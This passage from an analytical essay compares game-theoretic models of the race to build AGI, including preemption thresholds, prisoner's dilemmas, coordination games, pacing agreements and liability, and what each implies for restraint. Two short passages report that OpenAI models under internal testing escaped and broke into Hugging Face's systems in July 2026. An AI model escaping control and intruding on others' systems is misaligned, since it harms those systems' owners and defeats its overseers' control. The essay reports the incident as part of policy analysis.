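In the example, a state would need a gain of 2.22 to strike, or 112 if its loss from retaliation were 1,000. A worse war raises the required gain. So do enemy weapons that are hard to destroy, because they make $\pi$ low.

In Tan's view, the loser of the AGI race has no second strike, and holding back doesn't protect it from the winner's mistakes. *The Nuclear Fallacy*, a January 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the same argument without the algebra. It concludes that mutual destruction becomes "merely a baseline condition".

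But the nuclear formula assigns a payoff of zero to a state that holds back, which assumes that the enemy holds back too. A state that expected an attack within the hour would face devastation whether it struck or not, so much of $D$ would cancel there as well. Conversely, if an AGI developer could count on its rival to stay out, its threshold would be the break-even value of 2.22. The contrast therefore comes more from what each player expects the other to do than from the technology.

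A state that falls behind probably also has ways to respond. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) at first models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the most growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. The threat of sabotage might make leading less attractive, but it might also make a leader hurry to finish before the sabotage succeeds.

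### Would a smaller disaster slow the race?

Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that many people expect to make competitors more cautious, would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs, through liability or by sharing the prize. Tan's examples are a trading program that sets off a market crash, a system that cuts power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid, and criminals who use a freely available model to make a new pathogen. After such an event, developers might raise their estimate of $D$, but they would still enter at 1.11 because $D$ has cancelled.

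This leaves out a second lesson of a disaster, that catastrophe is more likely than people had thought. The safety probability $\pi$ doesn't cancel, because a leader collects its prize only if the system is safe. If developers lowered their estimate of $\pi$ from 0.9 to 0.75, the entry threshold would rise from 1.11 to 1.33, and at 0.5 it would be 2. The break-even threshold would rise from 2.22 to 4.67, and at 0.5 it would be 12. So a warning shot can delay entry even in Tan's own model, though by much less than it should.

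Smaller disasters also don't hurt every developer equally. A company whose system crashes a stock market can expect to face lawsuits and lose customers, possibly to its rival. Any part of the loss that falls on the leader alone stays in the equation and raises the entry threshold. The cancellation therefore applies more fully to human extinction than to the accidents that might come before it.

A first test of this view came in July 2026, when OpenAI models under internal testing escaped and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described it as the kind of warning shot that safety advocates had long worried about. The economist Joshua Gans, who had argued for letting AI develop until there was evidence of serious harm, wrote in *It's worse* (Gans, 2026) that there was now such evidence.

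OpenAI then slowed its model training to improve security (iTnews, *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security*). By mid-August, Siegler thought the frontier was "sort of paused", although the companies had no formal agreement (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026). In September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments, which the Atlantic Council discussed as a proposed slowdown (*What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity*, 2026). Martin doubted that the companies would slow down, because they still had incentives not to (*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*).

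That is more restraint than one would expect from Tan's argument, but it doesn't refute the argument. OpenAI had its own reasons to slow down after its models escaped. The White House was also planning to vet frontier models before release, so the companies may have been adjusting to rules they expected. Slowing the training of the next model is also easier than holding back a finished AGI while a rival has one too.

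### Equal safety

$D$ cancels exactly only if the chance of catastrophe is the same whichever developer goes first. Suppose a developer puts its own system's safety probability at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.92. If ten years of research bring $\pi$ to 0.9 in Tan's formula, an eleventh year brings it to 0.92, so the rival is about one year ahead on safety. Under winner-takes-all, the developer now prefers leading to following only above

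$$V=\frac{I+(0.92-0.90)D}{0.90}$$

The threshold rises from 1.11 to 1.33 if $D$ is 10, and to 23.3 if $D$ is 1,000. A developer that believes itself the safer one instead enters earlier when the catastrophe is larger.

The leading AI companies use similar methods, so their systems may well be about equally safe. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) also found that premature deployment is more likely when rivals' technologies are more closely correlated. But being about equally safe isn't enough when $D$ is very large, because even a small difference in safety, multiplied by $D$, exceeds the launch cost.

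### A comparison on a single day

The value of AGI moves at random in Tan's model, but volatility doesn't affect the thresholds because they compare payoffs at one moment and leave out the option value of waiting. The break-even and planner's thresholds are therefore the points at which entry stops being a loss, not the best points at which to enter.

The difference is large, because waiting makes the system safer. Suppose AGI is worth a constant 5, the launch costs 1, a catastrophe costs each player 10, and the winner takes all. Ten years of research bring the safety probability to 0.9, and everyone discounts future gains and losses at 4% a year. Tan's payoffs then give these release dates:

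| Who decides | Release after (years) | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two rivals, as soon as leading beats following | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Lone developer, as soon as it breaks even | 5.7 | 0.73 |
| Planner, as soon as the total breaks even | 8.0 | 0.84 |
| Lone developer, on its best date | 14.0 | 0.96 |
| Planner, on the best date | 16.3 | 0.98 |

The rivals release a system with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, because a one-in-five chance of a prize worth 5 covers the launch cost. Rivalry cuts safety research short by nearly five years relative to the break-even date, and by thirteen years relative to the date a lone developer would choose. The static comparison understates the harm from rivalry here.

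Tan's formula has the opposite fault when the follower gets a share, because the follower receives that share immediately and pays nothing for it. In the $10 billion case, a follower with 30% of the market had to pay its own launch cost and wait for the market to grow, and the first developer entered at $10.8 billion. With the same share and no risk of catastrophe, Tan's formula puts the first developer's entry at $25 billion, later than the lone developer's $20 billion. The formula is most believable when $S$ is close to zero, and it probably exaggerates how much a larger share for the follower would slow the race.

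### Expecting the rival to enter

Setting $L$ equal to $F$ compares going first with letting the rival go first, but leaves out the possibility that neither developer goes. Suppose AGI is worth 1.5 in the original example, and neither developer expects that to change. Leading then loses 0.65, following loses 1, and if both stay out, neither loses anything more. A developer should therefore go first if it is sure its rival is about to enter, but stay out if it is sure its rival will too, because by entering it would lose 0.65 and prevent nothing.

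The undercutting down to 1.11 began with both developers expecting AGI to be worth 3, a value at which someone was bound to enter. If neither developer expected an entry, they would have no reason to preempt each other. Tan assumes that someone will enter, since the model's game ends only when someone releases AGI.

Tan relies on the same assumption in holding that voluntary agreements to pause are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. At a value of 1.5, an agreement would need to convince each developer that the other will stay out, but it wouldn't need to change the payoffs. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) argues that when the risk is high enough, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too.

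## The view that shared danger can make rivals hold back

The size of the catastrophe matters a great deal if a rival might hold back. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research institute RAND, shows why with a game small enough to write out in full.

### One choice each

Two countries, such as the United States and China, each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk. They choose once, without knowing each other's choice. One of them will build AGI first and receive $A$, and the other will adopt the technology later and receive a smaller amount, $B$. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls below one half, to $x$.

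If either country accelerates, both pay $c$, the expected cost of the extra danger, such as loss of control, new weapons or a war between great powers. A country's expected payoff is then:

| This country's choice | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $\frac12(A+B)$ | $xA+(1-x)B-c$ |
| Accelerate | $(1-x)A+xB-c$ | $\frac12(A+B)-c$ |

Suppose both countries are at the baseline pace. A country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from ½ to $1-x$, but it also brings the cost $c$ on itself. It gains by switching only if

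$$\left(\tfrac12-x\right)(A-B)>c$$

For example, suppose finishing first is worth 100, finishing second is worth 20, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. The extra 20 percentage points are worth 0.2 × (100 − 20) = 16. The table shows what a country can expect if the cost is below or above 16.

| Who accelerates | Payoff if $c$ = 10 | Payoff if $c$ = 30 |
|---|---|---|
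| Neither country | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country | 66 | 46 |
| Only the rival | 34 | 14 |
| Both countries | 50 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 50 instead of the 60 they would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the report's title. When the cost is 30, a country that accelerates alone drops from 60 to 46. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium in this case, because neither country gains by leaving it. But mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, since a country that slows down alone drops from 30 to 14. Economists call this a coordination game, or a stag hunt.

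Tan summarized the condition for restraint as a cost above the first-mover advantage, but a much smaller cost is enough. In the example, where the advantage is 80, a cost of 16 suffices. Even if accelerating made victory certain, a cost of half the advantage would be enough.

Tan's cancellation appears in the right-hand column of the first table. If the rival accelerates, $c$ is in both rows and drops out of the comparison. If the rival keeps to the baseline, only a country that accelerates pays $c$. A country that is unsure of its rival should therefore hold back if the chance that the rival does so is above

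$$\frac{\left(\tfrac12-x\right)(A-B)}{c}$$

The two countries need less trust in each other when the danger is worse. If the harm is 30, a country needs to be 53% sure that the other will hold back. If the harm is 160, it needs to be only 10% sure, and if the harm is 1,600, only 1%.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already called the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma. They argue that anyone who wants to race because AGI would bring a decisive military advantage should also expect the race to raise the risk of war and of losing control of the technology.

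*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, assumes that nobody builds superintelligence if both sides hold back. Neither side then expects to gain by racing alone if the chance of doom exceeds $W/(W+D)$, where $W$ is the gain from winning and $D$ the loss from doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10%. One reader objected that a leader who hoped AI would save him from old age might value winning far more highly, which would raise the threshold. If winning is as good as doom is bad, it is 50%.

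According to the essay, this threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, but the trust a country needs in its rival does. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the chance of doom is 20%. If losing is only as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will too. If losing is as bad as doom, it has to be at least 80% sure.

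*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) adds a capability gap between the two countries, which gives the leader and the laggard different thresholds. At high enough risk, a country pauses even if its rival keeps racing. RAND's game can't produce that result because its $c$ is the same whether one country accelerates or both, so holding back alone makes no one safer.

### A bargain over many rounds

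In the repeated version of RAND's game, the countries choose a pace in every round, and AGI arrives in each round with the same probability, $q$. Until it arrives, they earn interim returns from ordinary AI. Suppose both countries keep to the baseline as long as the other does, and both accelerate for good after the first breach. If the interim returns are the same at either pace, this bargain holds whenever

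$$c>q\left(\tfrac12-x\right)(A-B)$$

With a 10% chance of AGI in each round, the cost required for the bargain to hold in the example falls from 16 to 1.6. The bargain therefore holds at a cost of 10, where the one-shot game was a prisoner's dilemma. A country that breaks the bargain gains an advantage only if AGI arrives in that round, before the other country has reacted. But breaking it makes AGI more dangerous whenever it arrives, because both countries accelerate from then on.

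A round is in effect the time one country needs to notice that the other has accelerated. If the loss is set at 10, the bargain fails when AGI has more than a 62.5% chance of arriving within that time.

Returns earned before AGI arrives can also undermine the bargain. With a 10% chance of AGI per round, the countries expect nine rounds without it first. If each earned 1 more per round when both raced, the nine extra units would offset nearly all of the loss of 10, and the bargain would fail. Abraham and colleagues accordingly find cooperation easiest when steady development pays better than racing in the meantime. That may be hard to arrange among companies whose customers want the newest model.

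The repeated game also assumes that acceleration affects who gets AGI but not when. If it also brought AGI sooner, developers would have less time to notice a breach and respond.

### Two firms that can stop for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh start with two firms that are already racing. Each firm's technology advances at full speed until the firm stops research, which it cannot restart. A firm that holds back in this way keeps selling what it has already built. Profit rises with a firm's own technology and falls with its rival's. As the more advanced firm pushes the frontier forward, it risks a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits for good. The hazard $h$ is the yearly rate of that disaster, and it drops to zero once both firms have stopped research.

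Should a firm go on for another month? If it does, it raises all its future profits by some percentage, but it also risks losing them all. It should stop when

$$\frac{\partial \ln(\text{profit})}{\partial(\text{own technology})}\le h$$

The left side is the proportional growth in profit from the firm's own progress. If an extra year of work raises profit by 30%, the firm keeps researching until the hazard reaches 30% a year.

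The growth rate depends on the rival's position, which sets a lower and an upper limit on how far the frontier can go. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. The upper limit is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it wrongly believed the rival was about to stop. Such a firm overestimates what it gains by continuing because it expects to pull ahead.

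Take a case within the range of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations. A year of progress makes a firm's product 30% more valuable, and between firms that are level it also adds customers at a rate of 50% a year, as long as the rival stands still. The hazard starts at 20% a year and grows by 40% a year. (These are all continuous rates.)

| Where the frontier stops | Years of racing | Chance of disaster by then |
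|---|---|---|
| Best point for the two firms together | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower limit | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper limit | 3.5 | 78% |

When both firms advance, neither wins customers from the other, so only the 30% counts for the pair and they would do best to stop after one year. Neither can bring this about, because if one stopped then, the other would carry on to pull ahead. After 3.5 years, the hazard has reached 80% a year, which is more than a year's lead is worth, so if one firm stops, the other sees it and stops too. Each firm knows this, so either can end the race by stopping. The same reasoning applies to more than two firms.

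In this model, shared danger stops a race that was already under way from the start, but it may do so very late. The firms also count only their own lost profits, so the best time for the two of them to stop may be far too late for everyone else.

The result depends on the danger ending when research ends. Fudenberg and Koh also sketch a case in which finished systems remain dangerous. A firm then compares the growth of its profits with the growth of the hazard, because it faces the existing hazard whether or not it stops. A severe but constant hazard gives it no reason to stop. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of technology even makes the race last longer, because firms that expect to lose everything soon have less to protect. An AGI that anyone could download would probably fit this case better than the main one.

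### Late news and low trust

A firm that stops first is exposed until its rival notices. Its own technology stands still, the rival takes its customers, and the rival's research keeps the danger alive. Fudenberg and Koh work this through for profits of the form

$$\text{profit}=e^{\alpha\,\times\,\text{own technology}\;-\;\beta\,\times\,\text{rival's technology}}$$

They set $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 0.25 (different parameters from the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of the earlier models), the interest rate at 10%, and the hazard at 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within twelve months. This puts the interest rate below $\alpha-\beta$, which violates one of their assumptions, but all the values stay finite because the hazard is so high.

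If both firms stop now, each is worth 10 times its current yearly profit. If both race until disaster strikes, each is worth 1.18 times that profit. A firm that stops while its rival never stops is worth 0.74 times that profit.

Suppose each firm knows that the other would stop on learning that it had stopped. Stopping first then beats racing forever as long as the news takes less than

$$\frac{h-\alpha+\beta}{r\alpha}=\frac{0.75}{0.05}=15\text{ years}$$

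on average. If it takes longer, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. With faster news, every equilibrium ends in a stop, though each firm would still prefer to be the second to stop and may hold out for a while. The delay shrinks roughly in proportion to the time the news takes.

Fifteen years is a very lenient limit, so in a case this dangerous slow news alone does little harm. Much more depends on whether a firm believes that its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm may be a "crazy" type that races whatever happens, and they call the chance that it isn't trust. With news that takes two years on average, there are three zones:

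- With trust below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- Between 9% and 17%, both firms may stop at once on an agreed date, but they may also race forever. Neither dares to stop first.
- Above 17%, stopping first can pay. Two firms that are both willing to stop may still race forever, but the chance falls quickly as trust rises. At 50% trust, it is at most about 4%.

The thresholds are this low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. When the hazard is 0.55 a year, just above the minimum at which these firms want to stop, trust has to exceed 44%.

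One would expect faster news to help, but at some levels of trust it first makes things worse. With trust at 8% and the hazard back at 1, the outcomes are:

| Average time until a stop becomes known | What can happen |
|---|---|
| 3 years | Both may stop on an agreed date, or both may race forever |
| 1 year | Both race forever |
| 3 months | One firm may stop first and the other follow |

When two firms agree to stop on the same day, each is tempted to continue until it sees that the other has stopped. If that news takes three years to arrive, continuing in the meantime is so dangerous that a firm does better to keep the agreement. If it takes only a year, the danger is small enough to make waiting worthwhile, so both firms wait and neither stops. In this example, the agreement breaks down once the average delay falls below 2.3 years.

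Still faster news allows another kind of coordination. Once the average delay falls to about seven months, a firm can risk stopping first, because it is exposed only briefly before a willing rival follows. But with trust this low, the chance that two willing firms race forever could still be above 50%, even when news takes three months.

### Firms that can slow down and speed up

Real developers can slow down, or pause and later resume. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets each firm pick any speed from zero to one at any time. Safety research raises a threshold at a fixed speed $g$ below one. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both firms face the hazard $h$ until safety catches up, even if they pause.

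Two firms at the threshold can either race, with both advancing at full speed, or pace, with both advancing at speed $g$. Profits take the same form as before. Suppose $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\beta = 0.06$, so $\alpha-\beta = 0.04$. Suppose also that $g = 0.5$, the interest rate is 10%, and the hazard is constant above the threshold.

If both firms pace, their profits grow by 2% a year without risk, and each firm is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.02) = 12.5 times its current profit. If both race, profits grow by 4% a year until disaster strikes, and each firm is worth 1/(0.10 + $h$ − 0.04) times its current profit. The two values are equal at a hazard of 2% a year. In general, pacing together pays more than racing together when

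$$h>(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

Racing stops being an equilibrium only at a higher hazard:

$$h>(1-g)\alpha$$

In the example this is 5% a year. The two conditions differ because a firm that slows down together with its rival loses some growth but avoids some of the damage from the rival's progress, so its net loss depends on $\alpha-\beta$. A firm that slows down alone still suffers that damage, so its loss depends on the whole of $\alpha$. Slowing down alone can still be worthwhile for the leading firm, because the danger depends only on the more advanced system and the leader can remove it for a while by slowing down.

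| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.3 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 3% | 11.1 | 12.5 | Racing and pacing |
| 6% | 8.3 | 12.5 | Pacing only |

At 3%, both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

Fiercer rivalry widens this middle range. If $\alpha$ were 0.50 and $\beta$ 0.46, pacing together would still yield more once the hazard reached 2%, but racing would remain an equilibrium up to 25%. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds because pacing then sacrifices less growth. With $g$ at 0.75, the original thresholds of 2% and 5% fall to 1% and 2.5%.

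The firms can also start holding back too late. At a hazard of 3%, two level firms that are more than 1.3 years of full-speed research ahead of the safety threshold would have to pause for over 2.6 years to let the threshold catch up. They do better to keep racing, because they would lose too much growth and face too much danger during the pause.

A simulation of two competing countries in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also suggests that the leader can remove much of the danger alone. If both countries race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. It falls to 29% if only the leader pauses for twelve months to do safety research, and to 27% if both pause. The leader can't pause for longer than twelve months without being overtaken, but a mutual pause can last 24 months. That lowers the chance to 7% if the danger ends once the first country has come through it, but only to 79% if the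 follower still has to go through the same dangerous stage.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Each firm in the pacing model can see how advanced the other is. In practice, AI companies use their newest systems internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a system and releasing it, during which the rival knows nothing about it. A firm that breaks the agreed pace can then race in secret for the length of the lag. By the time the rival finds out and starts racing, the first firm has a lead that it never loses.

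Pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. In the example, the longest lag depends heavily on the hazard:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 2.1% | 5 months |
| 2.5% | 2.2 years |
| 3% | 4.8 years |
| 5% or more | No limit |

Secrecy therefore matters most when the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile, or when rivalry is fierce. With $\alpha$ at 0.50 and $\beta$ at 0.46, the longest lag at a 3% hazard is only about six months. A firm that wants its rival to pace could gain by committing to reveal its internal progress, for instance to outside evaluators.

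The model also assumes that a system is harmless until its release. That assumption is out of date, because OpenAI's models escaped during internal testing in July 2026. If internal systems are dangerous too, a firm that races in secret exposes itself to the danger sooner, which makes cheating less attractive. But the model also leaves out the possibility that the firm uses those systems to speed up its research, which would make cheating more attractive.

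### Tan's reply

Tan's own payoffs contain a coordination game. Take again a launch cost of 1, a safety probability of 0.9, a loss of 10 to each developer in a catastrophe and a prize that goes entirely to the winner. If both developers try to enter at once, let a coin toss decide which one leads. Tan's three thresholds then mark out four ranges:

| Value of AGI | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival enters | Better for the pair |
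|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.11 | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |
| 1.11 to 2.22 | Hold back | Enter | Hold back |
| 2.22 to 3.33 | Enter | Enter | Hold back |
| Above 3.33 | Enter | Enter | Enter |

The second row is the suicide region, where each developer does best by matching its rival. A prisoner's dilemma arises only in the third row, where each developer does better by entering even if its rival stays out.

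A developer in the gap doesn't need to be very sure that its rival will hold back. If AGI is worth 1.5, the developer should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above 21%. That threshold falls to 1.8% if a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for each developer, and to 0.2% if the loss would be 1,000. The loss drops out of the decision only if the developer is certain that its rival won't hold back.

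In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan argues that the RAND report by Abraham and colleagues describes the time before a race, when countries can still choose whether to cooperate. Once the race is under way, Tan writes, the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred".

That is an assumption about beliefs, and a race in progress doesn't prove it. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* race from the start but still stop if each can see the other stop and trusts it to follow. A rival that is building AGI as fast as it can may also decline to release it if it expects a loss from doing so. But Tan is right if trust is very low, and after years of open rivalry, trust between the United States and China may well be low. The undercutting can still reach into the gap, too, if both developers expect AGI to be worth more than 2.22 before it becomes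 any safer.

Tan accepts that monitoring can change the outcome. If reliable monitoring shows that the rival won't be able to deploy AGI for a long time, the leader can ignore the threat and put safety first, even inside the gap. But monitoring may also lead to what Tan calls breakout instability, in which a lagging developer sees that its rival is almost ready and rushes out an unsafe system of its own.

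Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result partly because their firms can see whether a rival has stopped or slowed down. Tan's developers instead see how close a rival is to being able to release, so a finished AGI that its owner intends to keep off the market looks much the same to them as one about to be released.

Firms in the pacing model also have time to respond by racing, because a firm that breaks the agreement gains its lead gradually. In Tan's model, the first release ends the game, so the threat to race afterwards deters nobody. A developer would have to detect its rival's preparations early enough to act before the release.

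## The view that each developer waits for the other to go first

In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm would like its rival to be the first to stop. Developers can face the same standoff over entering the market, because going second has advantages. A follower can see how the leader's system fails before releasing its own. It can copy a working product for less than the leader spent inventing it, and it can sell to customers the leader has already convinced. If following is more profitable than leading, a developer has no reason to enter first.

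Economists call such a standoff a war of attrition. Both sides lose by waiting, but each would rather have the other move. *Quick or Persistent?* (Steg and Thijssen, 2015) summarizes the classic case, in which two firms share a market that can support only one. Both lose money, and each stays in the hope that the other will leave. In the paper's own model, two firms earn nothing while they share a market, and either can pay to move to a new one, which would leave each with a market to itself. Both hurry to move when the new market is much more profitable than the old one, but each waits for the other to go when it is only moderately profitable. Profits change at random, so the same two firms can switch back and forth between hurrying and waiting.

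### A cheaper launch for the follower

In *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages*, Dai, Jiang and Wang (2023) change one assumption in the models behind the $10 billion case, so that the follower pays less to enter than the leader. They cite the ulcer drug Zantac, which succeeded despite coming second.

Suppose the leader still pays $10 billion to launch, but the follower can copy its system and enter for $5 billion. The follower then enters as soon as the whole market is worth $20 billion. A developer that leads in a market of that size shares it from the start, so it pays the full launch cost for half the customers. Like a lone developer, the leader waits until its own share is worth $20 billion. The first entry therefore comes when the whole market is worth $40 billion, compared with $13.3 billion when launch costs were equal.

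Even at $40 billion, neither developer wants to go first, since the leader gains $10 billion and the follower $15 billion. One equilibrium is for a particular developer to accept the worse role and enter at once. In the equilibrium that treats both alike, each enters on a date the other can't predict. The chance of entry must be just high enough to make the other indifferent between entering and waiting. At 4% interest, a market worth $40 billion earns $1.6 billion a year. A developer that waits forgoes its half of that, $0.8 billion, but saves $0.4 billion in interest on the launch cost. If its rival enters in the meantime, it saves $5 billion. The rate at which each developer enters is therefore

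$$\frac{0.8-0.4}{10-5}=0.08\text{ a year}$$

If the market stayed at $40 billion, the average wait before either developer entered would be more than six years. At $60 billion, the entry rate doubles and the average wait falls to about three years.

Smaller discounts have quite different effects:

| Follower's launch cost | When the first developer enters |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | At a market value of $13.3 billion |
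| $8 billion | At $16 billion |
| $7 billion | At random between $20 billion and $21.3 billion, or from $41.3 billion |
| $5 billion | At random from $40 billion |

With a discount of 20%, the developers still preempt each other, though less eagerly. The third row has a gap because a follower that pays $7 billion waits until the market is worth $28 billion. A leader that enters at $20 billion can expect some time alone before then. Above $21.3 billion, that time is too short to make going first worthwhile, and half the market isn't yet worth enough to justify entry on its own. Growth in the market can therefore stop entry for a while.

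*Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2022) uses an earlier version of the model to find the best joint outcome for the two firms. One firm would enter at $20 billion and the other would never enter, because a second launch adds cost but no customers.

For AI, much depends on how quickly a rival can copy the leader's work. Dai and colleagues assume the follower can enter at the lower price as soon as the leader has entered. If copying an AGI took two years, the leader would have the market to itself for that time, and going first would look better. The model also splits the market equally whatever the order of entry, so a leader never keeps customers just because it came first.

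### Holding back to avoid starting a race

Two rivals may also wait when going first is an advantage. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000), two firms can each pay to start research on the same patent, whose value rises and falls over time. Discovery then comes at random, and the first firm to succeed gets the patent.

A firm that starts first may win the patent before its rival has begun. But starting first also pushes the rival to start sooner, because the rival could now lose the patent at any time. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one breaks away near the end.

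Whether the firms hold back and start together depends on how uncertain the patent's value is. Suppose the research costs $10 billion, the interest rate is 4%, and each active firm makes the discovery at a rate of 20% a year. If the patent's value has a volatility of 20%, then when the patent is worth $20 billion, starting alone is worth $4.3 billion to a firm and the best joint plan is worth only $2.1 billion. The firms therefore preempt each other, and the first starts when the patent is worth $12.6 billion.

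At 50% volatility, waiting for a much larger prize becomes more attractive. When the patent is worth $30 billion, starting alone is worth $7.3 billion, but waiting to start together is worth $7.8 billion. Both firms can then wait until the patent is worth $108 billion, well above the $59 billion at which a firm without a rival would start. An early race that begins at $16.7 billion is also an equilibrium. Weeds follows Fudenberg and Tirole in expecting firms to settle on the equilibrium that is better for both, but waiting requires each firm to trust the other not to start first.

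AGI developers have already started their research, so in that sense they are no longer waiting for each other. The argument fits a later step better, such as a first release that would push everyone else to release too.

### Learning from a rival's failure

Choi and colleagues combine the advantages of going first and going second in one model of AI safety. Two firms each have a system that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its system in the first of two periods, or test it in-house and decide in the second whether to release it. The test never fails a safe system, but it misses some unsafe ones. Releasing a system reveals whether it is safe. If it is unsafe, it causes a disaster at once, and the firm withdraws it before the second period.

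When one firm's system causes a disaster, its rival learns from it too, because the two systems are similar. If they are built from nearly the same methods and data, one system's failure is evidence that the other is also unsafe. But a firm that enters first with a safe system keeps more than half the market after its rival enters.

In a simple numerical example, a firm alone in the market earns 100 per period from a safe system and incurs 100 in liability from an unsafe one. If both firms are in the market, they split profit and liability equally, except that the leader keeps 75% of the market if the follower enters later. The two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, but one firm's test can be wrong when the other's is right. The two periods count equally.

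This example assumes a 57% chance that the systems are unsafe and a test that catches 90% of unsafe systems. If both firms enter immediately, each earns 50 in each of two periods if the systems are safe and loses 50 if they aren't, so it expects 0.43 × 100 − 0.57 × 50 = 14.5. A firm that enters alone expects 0.43 × 175 − 0.57 × 100 = 18.3. A firm that waits while its rival enters sees the result and follows only if the systems are safe, so it expects 0.43 × 25 = 10.8. If both wait, they share one period of profit, minus the losses from disasters that their tests fail to prevent, and each expects 16.1. The table adds three other cases.

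| Chance of being unsafe | Unsafe systems caught by test | Both enter now | Only this firm enters now | Only the rival enters now | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 90% | 14.5 | 18.3 | 10.8 | 16.1 |
| 59% | 90% | 11.5 | 12.8 | 10.3 | 14.9 |
| 63% | 75% | 5.5 | 1.8 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| 75% | 90% | −12.5 | −31.3 | 6.3 | 5.4 |

When the risk of a disaster is 57%, each firm does better by entering, whether or not its rival does. Both therefore enter, and each gets 14.5 instead of the 16.1 it would get if both waited for their tests. Waiting would also reduce the chance of a disaster to about 11%.

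At 59%, a firm enters only if it expects its rival to. If the rival waits, waiting is better (14.9 versus 12.8). If the rival enters, entering is better (11.5 versus 10.3), because waiting would leave the firm with a quarter of the market. Entering alongside a rival also halves the liability. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. It is a coordination game like the one in RAND's report, and both firms would do better if both waited than if both entered.

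At 63%, with the weaker test, both firms wait, although each would earn more if both entered. Each hopes the other will enter first and reveal whether the systems are safe. Waiting while the rival does this is worth 9.3 and carries no risk.

At 75%, both wait, and that is also best for the two of them.

These risks are so high only because a disaster costs a firm no more than one period's profit. If it cost nine times as much, the firms would make the same choices at risks of about 13%, 14%, 16% and 25%.

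Choi and colleagues describe a sequence in which rising risk moves the market from premature entry to too little entry, and then to no entry and no mistake. This doesn't happen with a single test. If the test catches 90% of unsafe systems, the firms go straight from entering too early to waiting once the risk passes 60%. If it catches 75%, they go from entering, which suits them both, to entering too little and then to rightly staying out. The sequence describes which mistake can occur for at least some quality of test and some degree of similarity. With the numbers used here, premature entry is possible up to a risk of 60%, and too little entry between 60% and 73%. Above that, firms wait whether or not they compete. (This leaves out races driven only by the fear of missing out, which can occur at higher risks as well.)

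Similarity between the systems can worsen both mistakes. It raises the chance that both firms will have a safe product and compete in the second period, when the leader's larger share pays off. But it makes a rival's release more informative, which is a reason to let the rival go first.

### A disaster that spares the firm that waited

In this model, a firm that waits loses nothing when its rival's system fails, whereas in Tan's model both firms lose. Suppose instead that the same total loss of 100 is always split equally between the two firms, whichever of them released the system. In the third row, a firm that waits while its rival enters then expects to lose 22.3 instead of gaining 9.3, and entering becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Entering also becomes the better choice in the last row, so both firms release systems that have a 75% chance of being unsafe. Each expects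 to lose 12.5, when it could have expected to gain 5.4 if both had waited.

So the hope that developers will wait and learn from each other's failures depends on those failures mostly hurting the company responsible, rather than being catastrophes for everyone.

### What liability can and can't correct

So far, "too early" and "too little" have referred to what is best for the two firms. What is best for society also depends on the gains to customers and the harm that the firms don't pay for. Choi and colleagues find that if the possible harm is large enough, and the second period doesn't count much more than the first, society does best when neither firm enters in the first period. If both firms wait, the tests can catch unsafe systems before anyone releases them.

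A level of entry that seems too low to the firms may therefore suit everyone else. If a safe system gives customers 300 for every 100 of profit, the waiting in the third row is a mistake for society only if a disaster does less than about 418 of harm. This result only compares entering now with entering after a test. If the harm is very large, even a system that has passed an imperfect test may be too dangerous to release.

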